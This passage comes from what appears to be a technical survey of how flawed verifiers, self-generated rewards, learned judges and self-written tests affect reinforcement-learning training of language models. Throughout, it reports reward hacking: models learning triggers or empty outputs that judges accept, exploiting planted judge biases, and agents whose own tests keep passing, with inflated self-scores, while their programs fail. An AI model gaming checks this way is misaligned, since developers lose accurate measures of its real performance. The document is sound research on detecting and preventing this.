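Egashira and colleagues tried the simplest way of doing this, replacing the flawed verifier with the oracle at regular intervals. When they used the oracle for one step in every ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but runs that would have collapsed still did so, slightly more slowly. Preventing collapse took one oracle step in every two.

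In most cases, the models still learned to include the trigger in correct answers despite the repair, and the flawed verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1. The models then learned almost entirely from the oracle steps, because the flawed verifier accepted every answer. A developer who judged the final model by its accuracy would be satisfied with it, but could not use the flawed verifier to pick out its correct answers.

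Moya and colleagues used outside checks in a more targeted way. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits of each answer. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint always passed. After ordinary GRPO training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

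Their correction audits a random sample of the accepted answers, finds the wrong ones, and makes those less probable. It then removes any part of that change that would slow the rise in overall acceptance. The final model's answers were correct 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. These results are encouraging, but the errors were all of one kind, the audits were always right, and the model had already seen many examples of the hack before GRPO began. Audits are less likely to help against a rare error, because they may never sample it.

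### Does the pattern hold for other verifiers?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Errors that a model can learn to trigger cause training to plateau or collapse, whether the flaws are planted or the model finds them in learned judges and test harnesses. Random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors that the model can't exploit have effects between these two. For instance, when the answer key contained wrong answers drawn from the model's own mistakes, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

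Errors are often correlated even when nobody exploits them. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined this in groups of answers from Qwen2.5. Gupta and Joshi report that it estimated the correlation between a checker's failures within a group of eight at 0.53, where 0 would mean the failures were unrelated. Some of that correlation may come from hard questions, which cause problems for several answers at once.

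The survey also explains some apparent contradictions between studies that found noise harmless and studies that found it destructive. The former had mostly flipped verdicts at random, while the latter had used wrong labels that followed the model's own errors. This reading is sensible, but Gupta and Joshi took their main distinction from Egashira and colleagues and sorted the other studies by it afterwards, and an error is easier to call exploitable once a model has exploited it. They compare only the direction of effects because the studies differ too much to compare their sizes.

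A more serious weakness is that 44 of the 46 training studies used a Qwen model. Models differ in how readily they find an exploit. In one study in the survey, researchers first trained six models on examples of which 1.2% contained hacking. Two models, both Qwen, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B and the others hacked little or not at all. So the evidence may overstate how often models in general find such flaws. The OLMo results make it unlikely that the basic effect is specific to Qwen, but they come from arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies on verifiers for agents.

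### What accuracy measured beforehand can justify

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, argues that errors tend to average out when a verifier ranks outputs, or selects training examples, from a process that had no access to its scores. Accuracy measured beforehand can support those uses. When the verifier's scores are used as a training reward, errors in one rare set of cases can make the reward unusable.

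A high J before training can be misleading. In the "reason step by" run, the phrase appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's answers before training, and about 84% of its answers were wrong, so the false-positive rate was at most about 15%. The verifier made no false negatives, so J was at least about 0.85. Training with it ended in near-total failure, while a verifier that accepted a random half of wrong answers, with a J of only 0.5, took the same model to 87.4%. Even a stricter rule can lead to a worse outcome. Egashira and colleagues found this when they accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, which lowered the initial false-positive rate. The models apparently learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

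A very rare trigger might not show up in the measurement. If it occurs in one in 1,000 answers, an audit of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none. A run the size of theirs samples 128,000 answers and would include the trigger about 128 times even if training never made it more common. If training raised the odds of the trigger by 10% at each step, the trigger would appear in half of all answers after about 73 steps.

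A J of zero or below is a good reason to reject a verifier before training. A high J justifies starting a run, but not trusting the verifier throughout, because training soon changes the model whose outputs were used to measure J. A verifier's error rates can also differ greatly between models that weren't trained against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier working without an answer key that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting an oracle reward alongside the training reward.

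*Rubric Dropout* (2026) is an example of more frequent measurement where no oracle exists. Every 20 steps, it scores the current model's answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A constant gap between the two scores may only mean that one judge is more lenient, but a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to trigger the training judge's errors. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and if the model learns to trigger errors in both judges, the gap can stay small while the answers get worse.

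## What can a system's own claims and self-assessment justify?

A model can act as its own verifier by reporting that a task succeeded, rating its confidence, comparing several of its answers, or writing tests for its own code. None of these checks uses a source outside the model, so whatever caused an error in the answer may also cause the check to miss it. Self-assessment is most useful where checking is much easier than answering.

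### Asking the model whether it is right

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes an influential finding that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes makes their answers worse. Self-correction is still somewhat useful when a model rechecks explicit constraints instead of open-ended reasoning.

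In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) tested a loop in which Qwen3-8B answered a question, judged its own answer, and revised it if the verdict was negative. The loop raised accuracy only from 1.5% to 2.1% on the hardest science questions, and accuracy on somewhat easier ones went from 11.5% to 11.4%. The model's scores for its own work rose over successive rounds while its accuracy stagnated, so the rising scores were not evidence of improvement.

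They then showed the model reference solutions, which made errors easier to find, and trained a second copy to give the same feedback without seeing the solutions. Accuracy on the hardest questions reached 21.0% with that copy as the verifier. The copy learned from feedback that relied on the solutions, so its success doesn't show that a model can learn to check itself unaided.

Untrained self-criticism was more useful when it didn't determine the reward. In another experiment, Wu and Raghunathan let a model use its own feedback to revise its answers to hard math problems, but rewarded it only if the final answer matched the answer key. Its accuracy on first attempts rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, close to the 31.2% it reached with feedback from the trained verifier. A model's assessment of its own work can justify another attempt, even when it's too unreliable to use as a reward.

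### Training on the majority answer

Agreement among a model's own answers is better evidence than a single claim. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned it into a reward. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the same questions that will later measure its performance, but without the answer key. For each question:

1. The model samples 64 answers.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
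3. Each answer that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. GRPO updates the model using 32 of the answers. The changed model later votes again, so the label can change.

This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, while Mistral-Nemo's fell from 0.8% to zero.

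At the start of the Qwen run, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. This is possible because a wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total, so most answers differed from the label.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 113, but the most common of the model's 64 answers is 116. If training used all 64, the rewards would be:

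| Final answer | Number of answers | Reward | Is the reward correct? | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 (wrong) | 10 | 1 | No | +2.32 |
| 113 (right) | 4 | 0 | No | −0.43 |
| Various other wrong answers | 50 | 0 | Yes | −0.43 |

Here 78% of the rewards are correct even though the label is wrong. When the label is right, every reward is correct, so an overall accuracy of 92% means that about 13% of the rewards on questions with wrong labels were wrong.

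Zuo and colleagues cite this high reward accuracy as a main reason the method works. On its own it would be a weak reason, because a verifier that rejected every answer would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. In the example, the vote accepts none of the right answers and a sixth of the wrong ones, so J is about −0.17. Despite the 78% accuracy, the update makes 116 more likely and 113 less likely.

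The benefit may come from questions whose majority-vote label is right. The rewards on those questions are all correct, and what the model learns from them may help it on the others, which can make later votes more accurate. In one run on another set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's final average accuracy was more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy, so it had done more than memorise its initial majority answers.

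### What happens over a longer run?

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why the gains may not last. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and β the weight of a KL penalty for moving away from the current model. If a round of training found the best compromise between reward and penalty, the new probability would be

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

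Each such round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether the answer is right or wrong. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 16.6% would reach 35% after one round and 80% after three. Real updates move the odds less than this, but in the same direction. When He and colleagues trained on each of four problems separately, the majority answer's share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

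Rewards for confidence have a similar effect. In a test on 25 separate problems, training with such a reward changed the correctness of the model's preferred answer on only three. On the other 22, it increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred.

These rewards eventually failed at the scale of a training corpus. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat training with true answers. Then accuracy on other problems fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. The team tuned the settings of five self-generated rewards, but even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps. In a run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct majority-vote rewards dropped from roughly 0.80 to 0.48 in about 260 steps while the training reward rose.

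The confidence rewards also had flaws. One rewarded the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, so it tends to be higher for shorter answers. The model learned to answer too briefly. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per token, and the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly. Self-certainty compares the model's next-token probabilities with a uniform distribution.

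An average score can hide some of the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority-vote training in which three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average first-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. The models had become more consistent on problems they could already solve.

With 32 or 128 training problems, He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps, whereas runs with 512 or more consistently collapsed. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, which is consistent with the much smaller KL divergence in those runs. This supports short runs on a small, fixed set of questions, but it doesn't show that a system could safely keep training on its own votes as new questions arrive.

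Self-assessment also held up better on a task whose answers are easy to check. In Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, He and colleagues had models judge their own expressions. The accuracy of those judgements dipped around step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the oracle reward kept rising. He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the verdict came from the model itself. Unlike voting, this method let the model check the arithmetic instead of relying on its preferences. The base model was still highly sensitive to the wording of the checking prompt.

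### Why can random rewards raise scores?

In one experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on those answers still improved the model's scores on two other benchmarks. This is hard to explain if training works by rewarding correct answers, so the rewards must have changed something besides the model's knowledge of which answers were right.

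The dispute over spurious rewards raises the same problem more starkly. Training on random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025. Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues, who first reported the gain from random rewards, attribute it to clipping. Clipping limits each change in a token's probability in proportion to its current value, so likely tokens can rise more than unlikely ones. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards could therefore amplify a habit the model already had, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. If so, the gain shows that the habit was useful but is not evidence about the quality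 of the rewards.

A second group of researchers blames contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their openings, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers, in which case part of the apparent improvement in reasoning would be recall.

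*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes that model strength explains the gains from random rewards. It finds the clipping effect too small to carry a useful signal, and it reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. A stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so training does it less damage and is more likely to end in a gain. If this is right, the gain shows that the model could tolerate a bad signal, which a weaker model might not.

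Newer evidence suggests that none of these is a complete explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, which OLMo-2 could not have memorised. They also trained two checkpoints of that model on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With the other set, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The same answers happened to be rewarded for both checkpoints, so the quality of those answers can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues propose that training draws out abilities the model has but doesn't yet use reliably.

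Their most striking scores come from the best of many runs. With the first set of answers, the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in one of 16 runs, but the average gain across all 16 was 4.5 points, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards may sometimes produce a good model, but picking out the successful run required a test with known answers because the rewards can't identify it.

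Whichever explanation is right, a rise in score doesn't prove that the reward was sound. The useful comparison is with a run on random rewards. In the Qwen experiment, training on correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, which was 7.7 more than training on random rewards. Gupta and Joshi recommend making this comparison, testing more than one model family, and using benchmarks newer than the model. Several of the largest gains in *TTRL* don't meet this standard, because they come from Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 15.1 points on MATH-500 is better evidence that voting can help, since random rewards did little for Llama models.

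### Tests that an agent writes for itself

An agent that can edit both its code and its tests can raise its score on the tests by changing either one, even though self-written tests look more objective than votes because a program runs them. Guo, Cao and colleagues studied this with seven language models and five Atari games in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026). In each of ten rounds, the model revised a game-playing program and its tests. The researchers then measured the final program's score in hidden games with slightly altered dynamics, such as actions that sometimes repeat.

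All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the final programs did worse than random play. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score on Seaquest, where its program scored zero and random play scores 68.4. Six of the 15 fell only slightly short, scoring the minimum of −21 in Pong, where random play gets −20.7. Because the game dynamics were altered, some tests may also have been accurate for the version familiar to the agent. Even so, the self-scores gave almost no indication of which programs would work.

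Sometimes the agent never found a good strategy. Other times it found one but later overwrote it, and its own tests kept passing. In one Breakout run, the hidden score reached 17.6, dropped to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the self-test pass rate stayed near 1.

Stricter rules for the tests didn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues tried allowing only changes that made the tests stronger and, separately, requiring each program to beat a trivial one. Under each rule, four of six models did worse on Breakout than with no rule. An agent can satisfy the first rule by adding many tests of situations that rarely matter, and the second by beating a trivial program while losing skills its previous version had.

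They also derive a limit for any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see:

false-rejection rate + false-acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distribution of that evidence differs between harmful changes and other changes. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both cases and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Since J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, the result means J cannot exceed TV. With a TV of 0.2, a gate that accepts only 5% of harmful changes must reject at least 75% of the others. The limit applies to any kind of evidence. For self-written tests, it shows that a cleverer rule for interpreting the results can't supply information the tests lack, but it doesn't prove that the tests are useless.

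Guo and colleagues' remedy is a hidden audit that compares each new program with the current one and keeps the current one if the new one is clearly worse. On Breakout, this raised the average final score for all six models, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0. However, much of the benefit may come from keeping the old version. In a pilot with four models and equal numbers of proposals, agents averaged 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when they used their own tests to decide whether to keep the old version, and 15.4 with the hidden audit. Self-written tests can therefore justify rejecting a change, which leaves a working program in place, but they are much weaker grounds for adopting a change without human approval.

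### How much outside checking is enough?

A self-generated reward may need only a little outside help. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that takes the model's majority answer and uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to decide whether to trust it. Across nine benchmarks, a model trained this way averaged 35.40, compared with 35.56 when trained on true answers, and the results for two other models were similarly close. Only 84.5% of the answers the check accepted were right. A Lean proof certifies only the formal version of a question, which can be a wrong translation of the original.

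Where proofs aren't available, people can label some of the answers. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the labels, but not when they chose the problems at random. A random label adds little if it falls on a problem where the majority answer is already right, and problems where the majority is confidently wrong can go unlabeled. Auditing a fixed percentage of cases without targeting them may therefore give false confidence.

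Even an inaccurate outside check can help if it is used to weight votes rather than discard answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes in each round, and uses an external tool to break that cycle. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool approved were right, but giving them extra weight still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made the results worse. Methods that add no outside information can delay a collapse, but they cannot correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

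## How hard can a learned judge be optimised against?

A separate judge can supply information that a model's own votes lack. But if the judge is a trained model, it also makes errors, and optimisation tends to find them. Developers use four main kinds of learned judge. A reward model is trained on human comparisons to give each answer a numerical score. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given an answer and instructions for assessing it. A rubric grader checks the answer against a written list of criteria, and a critic looks for a specific fault in it.

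### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise harder and harder against a fixed reward model. They let one "gold-standard" reward model stand in for human raters, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimised answers against those. The gold-standard model then supplied the true reward, R. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted one formula to each method of optimisation:

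Best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The constant *a* sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and *b* sets how soon it starts to fall. Both depend on the reward model's size and the amount of training data.

If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the true reward is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Keeping the best of n answers produces a divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, so the true reward peaks at about 150 candidates.

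| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 3.24 | 0.61 |

In this example, ten candidates give 83% of the maximum, and going from 150 to 1,000 loses only 5%. A developer who roughly knew where the peak was would have plenty of room for error. But the reward model's score keeps rising past the peak, so it doesn't show where the peak is.

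For reinforcement learning, the formula peaks where log d = a/b − 1, but a and b take different values for the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to raise the true reward and to damage it, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same optimisation pressure in both methods. Adding a KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence without measurably improving the true reward.

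*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model, so removing the judge doesn't remove the peak. Predicting the peak from the amount of preference data would be useful, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original study varied this amount without giving an explicit law for it, and still describes accurate scaling laws as a goal.

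### Why the true reward can fall

Noise alone can't produce such a fall, as Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove for a simple case. Suppose true quality G and the judge's score P both follow a standard normal distribution, with correlation ρ between them. Then

G = ρ × P + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is noise that is independent of P. Choosing the candidate with the highest P does nothing to Z, which still averages zero, so the winner's expected quality is ρ times the expected top score. A judge with ρ = 0.5 delivers half of what a perfect verifier would, however many candidates there are, and more candidates always help. For true quality to fall, score and quality must be related differently among the highest-scoring candidates than among ordinary ones.

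Their first experiment produced this result. Each task had a hidden program of four steps, built from six operations such as doubling a number or adding 1. A candidate program's true reward was the share of eight input–output examples it reproduced. For each task, they fitted the learned verifier to 1,000 labelled programs. It was a simple regression on a program's length, its operations and its pairs of operations.

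In Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment on 60 tasks, a random candidate scored 0.079 on average. Running every candidate and keeping the best raised the true reward steadily, to 0.831 with 2,048 candidates. When they used the learned verifier to choose, the true reward peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048. They write that pressure "inverts" an unsound verifier, but this overstates the result, because 0.104 is still slightly better than a random pick.

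These results come from toy programs and a deliberately shallow verifier. In a larger replication with about ten billion possible programs, true reward under the shallow verifier levelled off instead of falling. Under a stronger verifier built from decision trees, it kept rising up to 4,096 candidates, from 0.056 to 0.357. A better judge may therefore move the peak beyond the optimisation pressure that a developer actually applies, though the experiment doesn't show whether there is a peak beyond 4,096 candidates.

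### Refitting the judge on executed results

A developer can keep correcting the judge in use instead of starting with a better one. In each round of the toy experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar generated 512 programs, executed the 32 that the verifier scored highest, and refitted the verifier with the new results. Over ten rounds, the true reward of the verifier's top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306, while with a frozen verifier it fell to 0.125. Executing the highest-scored programs provides labels where the verifier's mistakes do the most damage. In the replication, 300 labels chosen this way helped more than 3,000 random labels did, but the advantage disappeared on real Python code, where one verifier had to cover many different problems.

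They also tried refitting the reward model during GRPO training. In four runs, they trained a small Qwen model on Python problems for 400 steps. Three of the runs used rewards from the same kind of simple reward model, and in two of those three, they refitted it every 25 steps on 10% of the latest answers.

| Source of the reward | Final training reward | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 |
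| Reward model refitted on a language model's judgements | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Reward model refitted on executed results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Execution of every answer | 0.460 | 0.460 |

The run with the highest training reward had by far the lowest true reward. Refitting on executed results recovered most of the difference and required executing about a tenth as many answers. Refitting on another model's judgements recovered less, because those judgements were off by 0.32 on average.

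There was only one run of each kind, and the reward model didn't cause every decline. Even the run that executed every answer finished below its best 25-step average of 0.687. The frozen run collapsed at a KL divergence of 1.35 nats, well below the 4 nats in the worked example, so a divergence that is safe with one judge can still lead to collapse with another. Reddy M and Karmakar had also hoped that the gap between the reward model's predictions and the executed results would warn of hacking, but its rank correlation with the amount of hacking was only 0.06.

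### A strong judge with a poor rubric

Answers to most medical or scientific questions can't be checked by running code, so developers often use rubrics. One criterion might be that an answer names a drug's main side effect. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models served as a reference panel. On medical answers produced before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

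Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. On medical questions, the wrong share of new credits grew from 39% to 65% under the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. Between steps 200 and 450, the model trained with the weak judge also lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. This loss suggests that the wrong share did not grow only because genuine improvements ran out.

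The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer met only some of them, they inferred claims that weren't in the answer, or they accepted an answer that was on the right topic but lacked the right claim. The strong judge made mistakes about one-seventh as often, in almost the same proportions.

Even so, the strong judge could not make up for what the rubric left out. The panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they compared medical answers using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% went to checking facts or penalising unwanted content, so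 adding material usually raised the score. Mahmoud and colleagues call this explanation correlational, and both verdicts come from models rather than doctors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes grouping criteria that must be met together, so that an answer can't earn full credit piecemeal.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the judge from the effect of its checklist. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to follow instructions that a program can check exactly, such as a word limit, but took the training reward from a judge with a checklist. The model started at 73.9% on the test and reached 87.2% when the program supplied the reward instead. The table shows its score after 200 steps with each combination of judge and checklist.

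| Source of the checklist | 20-billion-parameter judge | 120-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true requirements | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The smaller judge with DeepSeek-R1's checklist beat the larger judge with the weaker checklist. The judges also discriminated better when asked about one requirement at a time. The smaller judge's J was 0.14 for whole answers and 0.59 for single requirements.

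Dash and colleagues also used the model as its own judge, with the same weights in both roles. Its measured reward rose while its test score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. An update could now raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, which is impossible when the judge is a separate, fixed model. Extra training on labelled examples and a penalty for unwarranted approval prevented the collapse, and the best version reached 77.0%.

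### Empty answers that pass

Some judges approve answers with no content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. According to Gupta and Joshi, average approval rates for such answers ranged from 6% to 81% across judges, and larger judges weren't reliably safer.

A model can discover a judge's exploitable false positives during ordinary training. In one experiment described in the survey, five of ten runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed on mathematics problems. Most of them settled within about 170 steps on empty outputs, which are among the easiest false positives for a model to produce.

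The researchers then hardened the judge by training it to reject the contentless outputs that an automated search had found. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the hardened judges prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But a fresh search found outputs that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, models ignored a trigger that worked half the time, so these outputs may be harmless where honest answers usually pass. On problems so hard that honest answers seldom pass, a model could still learn to produce outputs that are rewarded 31% of the time. The hardening experiment covered only one pairing of model and judge.

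How soon a model starts exploiting a flaw in its judge depends on the flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta and Joshi planted eight biases in judges. They report that models began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps, starting later when the bias was less related to the task, and never exploited the other two. A pilot run of 100 steps could therefore miss a flaw that ruins a run of 500. An auditing agent with no access to the judge still flagged all six hacked runs.

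Judges that reason before giving a verdict can also be fooled. In another study in the survey, models hacked non-reasoning judges of every size tested. Models trained against reasoning judges learned to produce answers that fooled even the stronger judge the researchers used as their standard of truth. One of these models won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

### Is there an accuracy threshold?

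*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring a threshold. It tests whether a judge can tell if an answer matches a reference answer, and half of the answers are right. Gupta and Joshi report that in the accompanying training experiment, judges with 81% accuracy or lower harmed the model, while judges with 92% or higher improved it.

The range between 81% and 92% is unresolved, and neither figure carries over to other settings. In the rubric experiment, the weak judge had 83% agreement on medical criteria, and training with it produced a real improvement that was then partly lost. The rule-based checker Math-Verify scored only 67% on the same benchmark, largely because it did poorly on multiple-choice and free-text answers, yet developers use it successfully as a reward for mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a learned verifier that was far more accurate than Math-Verify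 but, as a training reward, improved on it by just 0.8 points. They also cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models but trained better models.

A judge's accuracy also depends heavily on the test cases. Yan and colleagues built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. Qwen3-4B scored 92.0% on the standard set but 72.4% on this one. Since 709 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, a judge that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%. Such disputed answers are less common in ordinary use than in this set, but training can push a model towards them.

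Testing how well a judge selects among candidates shows its strength better than measuring its correlation with true quality. Reddy M and Karmakar divide the average true reward of the judge's choice among n candidates by that of a perfect verifier's choice. On Python problems, this ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.73 for a weaker language-model judge as n rose from 2 to 32. For a stronger judge it fell from 0.86 to 0.82, a drop small enough to be chance. The weaker judge's correlation with true quality was only about 0.12, but a verifier with a correlation of 0.5 did worse in the larger toy experiment, with a ratio of 0.32 at 4,096 candidates. However, selecting among 32 candidates puts light pressure on a judge compared with a training run.

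### Would a panel of judges be harder to fool?

If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote among many of them would almost always be right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

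effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never make the panel equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one, even with access to the correct answers.

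Kohli studied evaluation rather than training, and chose many pairs on which people disagree. Still, the result suggests why averaging over judges may give limited protection. A panel can outvote one judge's weakness, but an error that most of the judges share is still rewarded every time. Reference panels have the same problem. The three models in the rubric experiment would amount to about 1.7 independent votes if their errors were as strongly correlated as those in Kohli's study.

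### Critics whose objections someone checks

A critic can be useful without being trusted to decide whether an answer is right. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic points to one thing that is probably wrong, such as a date in a biography, and an external validator checks only that. If the objection holds, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the answer gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models then train on the results, so the critic gets better at finding the errors the other model currently makes.

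The reasoning is that an answer meets all its requirements exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. If a critic could always find that requirement, one check would replace hundreds. False alarms do little harm because the validator rejects them. The critic's misses matter more, since a faulty answer earns full reward whenever the critic flags the wrong thing.

For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 5.7 times as many checks, and a conventional reward model reached 72.3%. Wu and colleagues used the same Wikipedia-based fact-checking tool as the validator and to measure the results. The comparison therefore shows that the critic used the tool efficiently, but not whether the model had learned to exploit the tool's errors.

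## What does passing an executable test establish?

An executable test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A pass establishes that the program gave the expected result on that run, but is only indirect evidence about any other input. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) repeats Edsger Dijkstra's observation that tests can show the presence of errors but not their absence.

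The faulty median function from earlier, which always returns a single middle element, shows three ways a test verdict can mislead. The function passes if the tests include no list of even length. A test that wrongly expects 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] accepts the faulty function and rejects a correct one. And if the function can change the file where the test program records results, it can record a pass whatever it computes. Adding more tests helps only with the first problem.

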